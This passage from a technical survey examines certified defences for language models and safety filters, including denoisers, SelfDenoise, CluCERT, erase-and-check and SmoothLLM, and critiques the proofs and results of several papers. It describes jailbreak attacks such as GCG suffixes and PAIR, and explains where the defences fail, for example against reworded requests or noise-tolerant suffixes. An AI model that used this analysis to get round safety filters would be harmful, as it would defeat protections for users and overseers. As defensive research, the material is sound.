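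A safety filter can have the same imbalance. The Llama-3-8B filter is instructed to answer "safe" when a text is unclear, so masking shifts its answers on harmful requests towards "safe" but doesn't change its answers on harmless ones. At β = 0.9, the average certified radius over 50 requests was 0.12, so at most six had a radius of one token or more. The filter must therefore have flagged the other 44 on no more than about 10% of their masked copies, and a majority vote would have passed all 44 as safe without any attack. The near-zero threshold counteracts this bias but causes more false alarms.

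## Repairing noisy text before the model reads it

Lowering the noise raises p_A but shrinks the overlap, whereas making the model better at reading noisy copies raises p_A without changing the overlap. The most direct way to improve the model is to *fine-tune* f (train it further) on copies with the same noise as those in the vote.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet classifier without modifying it, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. A network of the same design trained on noisy images reached 52%.

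Fine-tuning requires the weights and ties the model to one noise level. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) compared a new defence with RanMASK at a masking rate of 30% instead of the usual 90%, which meant retraining RanMASK's model to match the new rate. A customer of a closed model can't fine-tune it, so the alternatives leave f unchanged and alter its input.

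### A denoiser in front of the model

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser, D. The defender adds noise to the picture, D cleans the noisy copy, and f classifies the result. The smoothing theorem holds for any base model, so they certify the answer by treating D followed by f as a single base model. Then p_A is the probability that the pair gives the right answer.

The same reasoning works for masked text. When the noise hides every changed word, D receives the same input from the original and attacked texts, and so does f. D can make mistakes or even be easy to fool. Bad repairs lower p_A, which shows up in the vote count, but they can't make the certificate false.

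This depends on adding the noise first and giving D only the noisy copy. If D could look up the words the noise hid, it would pass the attacker's words to the model despite the noise.

Salman and colleagues' denoiser, D, also has a much easier task than finding the attacker's changes, because it only has to remove noise that the defender added. They point out that many earlier defences tried to remove the attack from the input, and that stronger attacks broke those defences.

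Repair doesn't change the overlap, so it can't raise the largest radius that the noise allows. The repaired text is a guess based on the visible words, so it adds no evidence about the original. Repair helps when f handles text with missing words badly.

Salman and colleagues tried two ways of training D. The obvious one rewards it for reproducing the clean picture. The other rewards it for getting a classifier to give the same label as on the clean picture. The second kind of training left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant, but it certified more pictures. It needs the classifier's gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide, so for that case they trained D on public classifiers as stand-ins. This worked almost as well:

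| ImageNet classifier | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no denoiser | 4% | 0% |
| Standard, denoiser trained on a stand-in | 31% | 12% |
| Standard, denoiser trained on the classifier itself | 33% | 14% |
| Trained on noisy pictures | 52% | 39% |

They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and certified more pictures on each than without a denoiser. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per picture, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37 with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error.

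Carlini and colleagues got much better results without training anything. They removed the noise with a public image generator, a *diffusion model*, which learns by estimating the clean picture behind a noisy one at many noise levels. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33% to 71%, partly because of a stronger classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, Salman and colleagues had certified 41% at the same radius. The diffusion model raised this to 56% with a fairly ordinary classifier and to 63% with a stronger one, so the denoiser probably accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10.

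A denoiser seems to work better when it is trained on many noise levels, even if it is used at only one. On CIFAR-10, a classifier was 60% accurate at σ = 0.5 with a denoiser trained only on that noise level, and 72% accurate with one trained on the full range.

When the noise is heavy, a diffusion model may invent convincing details of a different object, which the classifier then recognises. Carlini and colleagues think this is why their method certified only 13% of ImageNet pictures at radius 3, while the best specially trained network certified 23%. They reduced the problem by cleaning each picture in a single pass. The usual procedure takes many small steps and adds fresh noise at each one, which makes the pictures sharper but less faithful to the original.

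Diffusion models are still a standard choice for images, and Sun and colleagues built their base classifiers this way in 2025.

### SelfDenoise

A language model has already learned to complete text, so it can serve as its own denoiser. Zhang and colleagues call this SelfDenoise. It has five steps:

1. Hide a fixed percentage of the words, chosen at random.
2. Ask the model to fill the gaps with words that make the text fluent and preserve its meaning. The prompt includes a few worked examples. If too many words are missing, delete the placeholders instead.
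3. Ask the same model to classify the repaired text.
4. Repeat this for many masked copies and take a vote.
5. Use the votes to bound p_A, and calculate the radius as RanMASK does.

Step 2 has two options because a model given only a few scattered words may produce a sentence with a different meaning. In the 2024 version of the method, Ji and colleagues switch between the options at the point where 60% of the words are hidden. The choice depends only on the masking rate, which an attacker can't affect, so the proof still holds.

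Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDenoise on Alpaca, without any further training, using SST-2 film reviews and AG News items. They compared it with masking and voting alone, which they call RanMASK, although RanMASK as Zeng and colleagues designed it also includes fine-tuning. SelfDenoise had higher certified accuracy on both tasks for every amount of change from 1% to 10% of the words. At 5%, they reported gains of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These may be relative gains rather than percentage points, since elsewhere they describe a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%.

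On longer texts, these gains can't come from filling the gaps. Changing 5% of a 40-word news item means changing two words. For the overlap to exceed one half, the noise must hide at least 29 of the 40 words, or 72.5%. That is well above the 60% at which the method switches to deleting the placeholders, so Alpaca classifies only the 11 words that remain. Any valid certificate at this length must come from deletion. Alpaca apparently classifies a short string of real words much better than the same words scattered among 29 placeholders. In a 20-word review, 5% is one word, and hiding 11 words (55%) is enough, so filling the gaps could help there.

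The certified levels are less certain than the comparison. For the calculation, Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's printed procedure, which returns a radius one word too large. They also mention RanMASK's correction factor but don't state whether they used it. Any error from these sources would affect both methods.

The accuracy figures don't depend on the certificate. The next table gives them with and without attacks by DeepWordBug and TextBugger, two programs that edit characters. In these tests, the programs could edit at most 10% of the words.

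| | SST-2: no attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | AG News: no attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Masking and voting | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Without repair, masking gave almost no protection against these attacks. Accuracy on unattacked text was one percentage point higher with repair on SST-2 and one point lower on AG News. Every figure is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 test texts per task, so each of these differences would amount to two texts.

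Repair also helped in the 2024 version's jailbreak tests on Vicuna, which measure refusals and don't provide certificates. With 30% of the words hidden, it raised the refusal rate against the ready-made suffix attacks from 86% to 100%. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, was aimed at the defended model itself, and there repair raised the rate only from 66% to 68%.

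Where fine-tuning is possible, it still looks at least as good as repair. *MaskPure*, which also fills the masks before classifying, reports 94.0% accuracy on AG News with 60% of the words hidden and 93.1% with 70% hidden. RanMASK's fine-tuned model scores 1.7 and 1.4 points higher, respectively.

### CluCERT

SelfDenoise doesn't check its repairs, and it calls a language model to make each one. CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, is meant to fix both problems. A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps only the top few. It then makes altered copies of this shortened text by replacing words at random positions with synonyms from a dictionary and from lists of words with similar embeddings. A small model converts each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups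 similar copies. The vote includes only the copies in the largest group.

Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, reached only through queries, with 1,000 altered copies per text. Besides the usual two tasks, they tested GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the baselines the same shortened texts and reported these average certified radii, in words:

| | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
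|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and voting | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The average radius above 1 in the mathematics column is implausible. It would mean that, for many problems, ChatGPT-3.5 provably gives the same answer whatever number the attacker writes in. The largest valid radius is zero for a question like "What is 48 minus 17?" and for most word problems. The certificate has several errors.

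The filter can make the majority look bigger without making it any harder to overturn. Suppose that 60 of 100 altered copies fall into one group and get the answer "positive", while the other 40 fall into a second group and get "negative". The filter keeps only the largest group, so the vote is unanimously "positive". If an attacker changes the text so that 11 of the 60 copies move to the second group and get "negative", that group becomes the largest, with 51 copies, and the vote becomes unanimously "negative". A unanimous vote would normally survive a change to almost half of the copies, but this one flips after a change to 11.

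Wang and colleagues' proof of their limit on how far an attack can shift the votes covers only unfiltered votes. A further theorem states that clustering enlarges the certified radius, but it assumes that clustering raises the right answer's share, and it applies the unfiltered limit to the filtered votes. A valid filter could judge each copy separately by a fixed rule and count a discarded copy as a vote for no answer instead of removing it from the total.

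CluCERT's use of synonyms is a more basic problem. Its proof uses the masking overlap, which assumes that an altered copy contains no trace of the hidden words, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a synonym. If the attacker changes "good" to "dreadful", the noise might turn "good" into "fine" and "dreadful" into "awful". The two copies then differ at the changed position, even though that position counts as hidden in the proof. SAFER avoids this mistake by using the overlap between synonym sets.

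There are two smaller gaps. The calculation uses RanMASK's correction factor, which is unsound against an attacker who chooses which positions to edit. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, while the attacker edits the full text. A single edit could alter the importance ranking and so change several of the words the method keeps.

CluCERT's radii are therefore not guarantees, at least not against arbitrary word changes, but the attack tests are still informative. With Vicuna as the base model, TextBugger succeeded on 30% of AG News items under CluCERT, 34% under SelfDenoise and 47% under masking alone. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise at processing 1,000 copies of a text, mainly because looking up synonyms is quicker than generating text. However, the synonym lookup also breaks the overlap argument.

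### Which models can repair text

Chen and colleagues compared four denoisers on the 50 AdvBench requests, placing each in front of the same safety filter built on Llama-3-8B. One was a diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted text. The other three were ordinary language models given written instructions. The table gives the average certified radius, in tokens, for changes anywhere in the request (β = 0.1), and the average certified length of an added suffix (β = 0.25).

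| Denoiser | Changes anywhere, masking | Changes anywhere, random replacement | Suffix, masking | Suffix, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion language model | 1.82 | 1.54 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 1.42 | 6.30 | 1.28 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros occurred because the two small models didn't follow the instruction. Vicuna repeated the prompt word for word, and Llama-3 often replied "(no output)". In both cases, the filter had nothing harmful to detect. Chen and colleagues conclude that small models may need fine-tuning for this task. But Alpaca, another early open model, did well enough in SelfDenoise, where the prompt included worked examples and the texts were film reviews and news. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones follow instructions far more reliably.

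GPT-4o also needed careful prompting. In early attempts, it changed words that the noise had not altered, put several words in one gap, or refused to restore some text as inappropriate. The final prompt forbids all three and explains that accurate recovery helps the safety filter.

Chen and colleagues think grammar explains why GPT-4o's radius under masking exceeds the human bound. Their bound for "How to make an explosive bomb" allows for an edit that turns "to" into "don't", which reverses the meaning but is ungrammatical. When the noise hides "to", GPT-4o restores a grammatical sentence, and the request stays harmful. They add that the bound still applies if real users don't always write grammatically.

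### Why replaced words are harder to repair

Masking marks exactly which words are missing, so the denoiser can rely on the rest, whereas with random replacement any word might be noise. GPT-4o tended to change too many words under random replacement, and it often replaced harmful words with harmless ones. Its average radius fell by about half, and its certified suffix length fell from 6.30 to 1.28. The diffusion model, which had learned to undo this particular noise, lost very little.

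For each odd word, the denoiser should weigh whether the user wrote it or the noise put it there. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the noise puts "bomb" in a given position about once in 500,000 copies. If users write "bomb" in that context more often than about once in 450,000 texts, a "bomb" in the noisy text is probably original, and the denoiser should leave it alone. GPT-4o's tendency to replace odd words is wrong by a wide margin here. Chen and colleagues doubt that better prompts would be enough and suggest fine-tuning.

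### Repairs that change the meaning

Masking doesn't remove the problem altogether. In the example where "hack into a corporate network" became "log into a corporate network", the repair was perfectly reasonable as a guess. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal denoiser as choosing a repaired text x₀ for a noisy copy z with probability proportional to

p(x₀) × p(z|x₀),

where p(x₀) is how common the text is in ordinary writing. Under masking, every way of filling the gaps has the same p(z|x₀), so only p(x₀) matters. People write about logging into networks more often than about hacking into them, and a good denoiser will therefore drift towards harmless requests.

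If a denoiser turns a request to hack into a network into a request to log in, the effect depends on what the system does with the repaired text. A chat model that answers the repaired request explains how to log in, and no harm results. Such changes also help against optimised suffixes, because a denoiser is unlikely to restore a damaged string of gibberish. But a safety filter reads the repaired copies to decide whether to let the original prompt through. If enough copies look harmless, the chat model receives the request to hack into the network. The certificate allows for this, since each such repair lowers p_A.

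A denoiser that is too ready to restore harmful text can cause false alarms. GPT-4o's prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the text is harmful, and its one worked example restores a request for a bomb tutorial, which may encourage the model to fill ambiguous gaps with harmful words. With β = 0.1, the noise hides the last word of "how to make a cake" in a tenth of the copies. If GPT-4o fills that gap with "bomb" once in every 2,000 such copies, about one copy in 20,000 (0.00005) looks harmful. That exceeds the filter's threshold of 0.000046, so the filter blocks a request for a cake recipe. Anyone who changes the denoiser therefore has to measure the false alarms again.

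## What is certified when a model screens prompts or writes text

Smoothing takes a vote, which requires a fixed list of answers. A sentiment classifier has two possible answers, but a chatbot writes free text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu et al., 2025) points out that smoothing becomes useless if every possible reply counts as a separate answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. A chatbot might refuse all 1,000 noisy copies of a request but word the refusal in 600 different ways. No single wording would then have a majority, even though the model refused every time.

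### Three ways to get a fixed list

Chen and colleagues describe three ways to reduce a chatbot's behaviour to a few labels.

One approach is to certify that a detector, which screens prompts before the chatbot sees them, still flags a particular harmful prompt after any change of up to a given number of tokens. This doesn't require judging the chatbot's replies, but the proof doesn't show whether the detector's labels are right. It also doesn't cover what the chatbot does with prompts that the detector lets through.

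Another approach is to certify the first word of the reply. Many optimised jailbreaks search for a string that makes the chatbot begin with "Sure", because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to comply. Here f is the probability that the reply begins with some other word, so nobody has to judge the reply. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The likely reason is that the most probable token must have a probability of at least 1/V. If "Sure" has less than that, a model that always picks the most probable token won't pick it.

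With 50,000 tokens this threshold is 0.99998. The masking guarantee can't exceed β^d, so certifying against even one changed token would require hiding 99.998% of the prompt. The result would also prove fairly little, because the way a reply begins doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A harmful reply can begin with "Here are the steps", and Chen and colleagues note that attacks that stop too early sometimes produce a reply that begins as the attacker wanted but then refuses.

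The most general option is to certify judged replies. The chatbot answers each noisy copy of the prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. A judge could also check whether code runs or a sum is right. The chatbot and the judge together act as the base model. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes SmoothLLM's vote in this form, where the vote counts as a jailbreak if the share of replies the judge labels as jailbreaks exceeds a chosen margin.

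The certificate then gives a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get a reply the judge would call safe. For text, this bound is too low to be useful. With β = 0.25 and two changed tokens, masking can guarantee at most 6% safe replies. A bound this low is still useful for a detector, because its owner can set it to block a prompt when only a few copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore certify only detectors, and suggest that useful bounds for judged replies will need more information about the model than p_A.

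### Judging replies to noisy pictures

Certifying judgements of a model's replies is more promising when the attacker changes a picture, because the noisy versions of the original and altered pictures overlap heavily under Gaussian noise, so a majority vote can work. Seferis and colleagues studied vision-language models, which read a picture and a written request and reply in text. They defended against an attack in which the attacker pairs a harmful request with an ordinary picture, which may be unrelated to the request, and adjusts the pixels until the model complies.

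One method leaves the request unchanged, makes many copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and has a judge label the reply to each copy harmful or harmless. If most replies are harmless, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as in the 2019 theorem, where p_A is the probability of a harmless reply. The certificate covers one request with one picture. It means that after any pixel change within the radius, more than half of the noisy copies would still get a harmless reply.

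The guarantee covers a label, and Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed model doesn't produce the same kind of output as the original. If a system answered from a single noisy copy, almost half of its replies could be harmful without violating the certificate. To prevent this, the system would have to take the vote and then return a reply that the judge had called harmless.

They also propose two other uses, though their experiments cover only harmful and harmless replies. A robot's commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", already form a fixed list. For open-ended questions, the judge could compare each reply with earlier ones and count those with the same meaning together. The second use needs more care, because the theorem assumes that a reply's label doesn't depend on the other replies in the sample. If the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the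 count depends on which reply came first.

### When the judge is wrong

Let p be the true probability of a harmless reply and q the probability that the judge labels a reply harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate, ε, in both directions. Then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The defender estimates a lower bound on q from the votes and converts it into a lower bound on p. If the bound on q is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the bound on p is 0.944. With σ = 0.5, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Correcting for the judge's errors increases the radius because errors of this kind pull a lopsided vote towards one half, so the true vote must be more lopsided than the observed one.

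This formula requires the exact error rate. If the defender knows only that ε is at most 0.05 and the judge makes no mistakes, p is 0.9 and the radius of 0.80 is too large. A second theorem instead uses q itself as the bound on p, which is valid for any ε below one half.

Both results fail if the judge makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, as most judges probably do. Suppose only 40% of replies are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 58% of all replies harmless, and the defender wrongly certifies that most replies are harmless.

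The repair is simple. If the judge passes at most a share b of harmful replies, then whatever its other errors,

p ≥ (q − b)/(1 − b).

With q = 0.9 and b = 0.05, this gives 0.895 and a radius of 0.63, so a good judge's errors reduce the radius very little. With b = 0.3, the radius is 0.53. Someone has to measure b, but only on replies to noisy copies of the original picture. Whether a reply is truly harmless doesn't depend on the judge, so the smoothing theorem applies directly to the true labels and covers the attacked pictures.

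### How many noisy pictures are enough

Running a large model 100,000 times per picture is expensive, and Seferis and colleagues worked out how much radius a defender loses by using fewer copies. If p_A is mostly above 0.7 across the test set, the average radius with n copies is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius with unlimited copies. The number z depends on the permitted chance of error and is 3.29 for 0.1%.

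| Noisy copies | Predicted share of the full radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The test used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model from 2024, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about 50% of that with 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%. Using 80 to 100 copies instead of 10,000 also lost about 15% of the certified accuracy.

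On four A100 graphics cards, any number of copies up to 50 took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Certification failed for one of the four plotted requests because LLaVA mostly gave harmful replies to it even without an attack.

The average radius was similar to those of image classifiers. This result may overstate how well the method would work on other tasks, because LLaVA can refuse a harmful written request without recognising anything in the picture, so heavy noise has little effect. A question about the picture would be harder to answer under the same noise. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the request. Seferis and colleagues left adding noise to text for future work.

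### A detector with a very low threshold

With text, the practical choice is to certify a detector and set its threshold very low. Chen and colleagues use 0.000046 with β = 0.1. From their formula for masking, certifying d changed tokens requires

p_A ≥ 1 − β^d + τ.

The last column below gives the largest number of noisy copies, out of 100,000, on which the detector can miss the harmful request and still get the certificate. It uses the same 1% chance of error as Chen and colleagues.

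| Tokens changed | p_A required | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900046 | about 9,770 |
| 2 | 0.990046 | about 920 |
| 3 | 0.999046 | about 70 |
| 4 | 0.999946 | 0 |

A radius of 5 is impossible because β⁵ is 0.00001, which is below the threshold. Under the formula from Chen and colleagues, a detector that misses 50 copies has a radius of 3, and one that misses 500 has a radius of 2. This contradicts their remarks that the only possible radii in this setup are 1 and 4, and that a few errors reduce the radius from 4 to at most 1.

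The threshold has to be this low because the masking guarantee shrinks so quickly that, even at a threshold of 0.1%, it would in practice cover at most two tokens. The defender cannot lower the threshold further without risking false alarms, and Chen and colleagues want none on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless question, the defender can be 99% confident that it flags less than 0.0046% (0.000046) of all possible copies, so that is the lowest threshold a sample of this size can support.

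A few false alarms are enough to block a harmless prompt, so Chen and colleagues wrote very cautious instructions for general-purpose language models. They decided against Llama Guard, a ready-made safety filter, because it raised more false alarms.

The threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. If an attack has pushed the share of flagged copies down to the threshold, only about one copy in 22,000 is flagged, so the defender needs about 100,000 detector calls to have a 99% chance of seeing even one. The defender has to make these calls for every prompt, including the harmless ones.

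Protection against smaller changes takes fewer calls. If the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, it still flags at least a share β^d of the copies after d tokens change. A 99% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy then takes 44 calls for one changed token, 459 for two, about 4,600 for three and about 46,000 for four.

In one appendix, Chen and colleagues write that developers do the heavy sampling once and users then need only a constant number of queries. If that means one query or a handful, it can't be right for a detector with such a low threshold, because a single noisy copy would catch an attack at the threshold only once in 22,000 tries. They concede elsewhere that the sample size limits the method's practical use.

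### Certified radii for harmful requests

Chen and colleagues calculated average radii for several detectors on the 50 AdvBench requests, with β = 0.1 and a diffusion language model as the denoiser. The last row gives their human bound.

| Detector | Masking (tokens) | Uniform replacement (tokens) | SmoothLLM (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
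| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Human bound | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The headline result is 2.02 tokens for GPT-4o under uniform replacement. Masking gives 2.00, and the difference amounts to one extra token on one of the 50 requests. GPT-4o is already close to the human bound, so a better detector could gain very little on requests this short.

The SmoothLLM column looks better only because its radii are measured in characters. An attacker who replaces a five-letter word can change five characters, which is more than the average radius of any detector in the table.

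The certified lengths for suffix attacks are longer. Chen and colleagues padded each request with 50 arbitrary tokens for the suffix to replace, and applied the noise to everything except a fixed number of tokens at the start. The table gives, in tokens, the average certified length for the Llama 3 detector and the longest length that masking allows at the same threshold.

| β | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
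|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.87 | 6.57 | 12.35 |
| Uniform replacement | 3.72 | 6.41 | 11.47 |
| Limit for masking | 4 | 7 | 14 |

More noise reduced the average radius for changes anywhere in the request, but it increases the average radius for suffixes, because the noise can leave the request intact and fall mainly on the suffix. The results are close to the limits, which suggests that the overlap is the main constraint. If β is 1, the detector receives only the protected tokens, so no suffix after them can have any effect.

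The defence depends on knowing how many tokens to protect, but a real prompt has no marker showing where the request ends. If the defender protects 20 tokens and the request has 12, the first eight tokens of the suffix receive no noise, and the certificate fails. If the request has 40, the noise damages half of it.

The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 tokens to GPT-4o, but the results table gives that figure for Llama 3. An appendix gives the threshold for β = 0.25 as 0.00046, but that would limit masking to five tokens, so the average of 6.57 must come from the lower threshold of 0.000046.

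### Erase-and-check

If the attacker only adds tokens, the defender can undo the attack by deleting them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this to build a certificate that needs no random noise. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then again with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on, up to a chosen maximum of d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

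Suppose an attacker adds a six-token suffix to a request for bomb-making instructions, and d is 10. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests has the last six tokens removed, which leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. Erase-and-check therefore catches a share of harmful prompts under attack that is at least the filter's accuracy on clean harmful prompts.

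Kumar and colleagues needed only to run their filters on clean AdvBench requests to calculate certified accuracy. Llama 2, given written instructions, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. For comparison, they cite an attack that used 20-token suffixes to reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%. DistilBERT's detection rate on other harmful requests may be below 100%, since it had trained on 400 other AdvBench requests, and a filter that misses one request in 50 would still have a 9% chance of catching all 120.

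These percentages stay the same however large d is. What grows is the number of checks, especially when the attacker can put the tokens anywhere. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three cases. For a prompt of 20 tokens and up to six added tokens, the method needs this many checks:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

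With DistilBERT on one A100, the scattered version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two added tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. The method also works for several separate blocks, but the number of checks rises steeply with each extra block.

Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, seven checks give a false alarm on 0.7% of harmless prompts, 106 checks on 10%, and 60,460 on practically all of them. Kumar and colleagues largely avoided this with DistilBERT by including shortened versions of harmless prompts in its training data. It passed 98% of harmless prompts in the suffix version and 99.2% when they allowed six scattered tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, passed 97% with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Its pass rate fell faster when the added block could be anywhere, so Kumar and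 colleagues stopped at 12 tokens in that version.

Erase-and-check would raise some false alarms even with a perfect filter. If someone asks how to make a bomb shelter, deleting the last word leaves a request that any filter should flag. Kumar and colleagues tested on ChatGPT-written prompts, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. Few of these are likely to become harmful when words are deleted, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on prompts about medicine, security or crime. Erase-and-check would also flag a harmful request followed by a suffix that makes it harmless, such as "do not answer this question".

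### Why one flagged version is enough

Erase-and-check is closely related to a smoothed detector with a threshold near zero. Both block a prompt even when very few of its copies are flagged. This is reasonable because attackers try to make harmful requests look harmless, and rarely the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues flag a prompt if the filter flags any one of its shortened versions. With d = 20, this rule covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens and requires the filter to flag only the original request. They compare it with a majority vote over the same versions, which can't certify a suffix of more than 10 tokens. Certifying even 10 tokens requires the filter to flag at least 11 versions of the clean request, and many of these no longer contain the harmful part because AdvBench requests average only about 16 tokens.

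The deletion-based guarantee has a narrower threat model. The original request must survive intact inside the attacked prompt, because deletion can't restore a word that the attacker replaced. If an attacker adds a suffix and also swaps one word of the request, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas a word-change certificate covers the swap if its radius is at least one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, makes the same point about attacks that reword the whole request, where the theorem remains true but no deletion recovers the harmful prompt.

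Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. Against optimised suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it caught more than 90% of harmful requests in under 0.03 seconds each, while DistilBERT without deletions caught none at the full 20 tokens. The original proof no longer applies, because the random selection may leave out the one version that equals the original request. In the worst case, where the filter flags only that version, the chance of catching the attack is 30%. The measured rate was much higher, probably because the filter also flags versions that keep a few tokens of the suffix or lack a few tokens of the request.

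## SmoothLLM and other noise-based defences against jailbreaks

The certificates for harmful requests cover a few changed tokens or a short suffix, but many attacks change more than that. Optimised suffixes can run to 20 tokens, and a fluent jailbreak, which wraps a request in ordinary prose such as a story or a role to play, can replace the whole prompt. To stop these larger attacks, several defences alter copies of the prompt and take a vote. The main ones have no certificate of this kind and rely instead on test results, or on guarantees that assume something about the attack.

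### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that optimised suffixes are brittle. Randomly changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. The defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM changes characters all over the prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically about ten.
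2. In each copy, replace a random q% of the characters with random ones. (Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous stretch.)
3. Send each copy to the model.
4. Have a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
5. Take a majority vote, with a tie counting as "not a jailbreak".
6. Return one of the replies that agree with the vote.

If most replies are judged to be jailbreaks, the last step returns one of them, because the vote in effect decides whether to comply or refuse. In the tests with optimised suffixes, the judge checked each reply against a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply without one as a jailbreak, including a normal answer to a harmless question.

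SmoothLLM worked well against suffix attacks in the original tests, which used models from 2023. GCG, the standard optimisation attack, succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna and about half of them against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies cut the rate on Vicuna to 14%, since the attack then had to work on both. But the rates below 1% come from the best combination of N and q that Robey and colleagues tried, and a defender facing an unknown attack can't choose the settings that way.

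SmoothLLM was much less effective against fluent jailbreaks such as PAIR than against GCG. At one fixed setting, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. A simple filter that rejects improbable text worked as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, but PAIR still succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna with the filter in place.

The noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, fell from 77% to 72% at best. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, it fell from 33% to between 23% and 26%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Robey and colleagues also tried replying to the unaltered prompt after the vote, and the models then followed instructions as well as they did without the defence. (As printed, this variant replies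 to the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. That would let an attack through whenever the model refused even one copy, so the experiments presumably used the opposite rule.)

### A guarantee that assumes the attack is brittle

SmoothLLM's guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack string. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Let a be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. For a k-unstable suffix, this is simply the probability that the noise changes at least k of its characters, which depends only on k, q, the size of the alphabet, and the lengths of the prompt and suffix. The probability that the vote stops the attack is then

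C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, added up over every t from N/2 to N.

The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With ten copies, the formula gives these probabilities of stopping the attack:

| k | 5% of characters changed | 10% of characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | almost 0% | 99.3% |

With 5% noise, SmoothLLM goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure as k, the number of character changes needed to stop the attack, rises from 2 to 8. The defender doesn't control k. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a string that tolerates more changes, and the theorem sets no limit on how many. The theorem only gives the probability that random noise changes enough characters. That changing them stops the attack is an assumption, and it is most of what a robustness proof would have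 to show.

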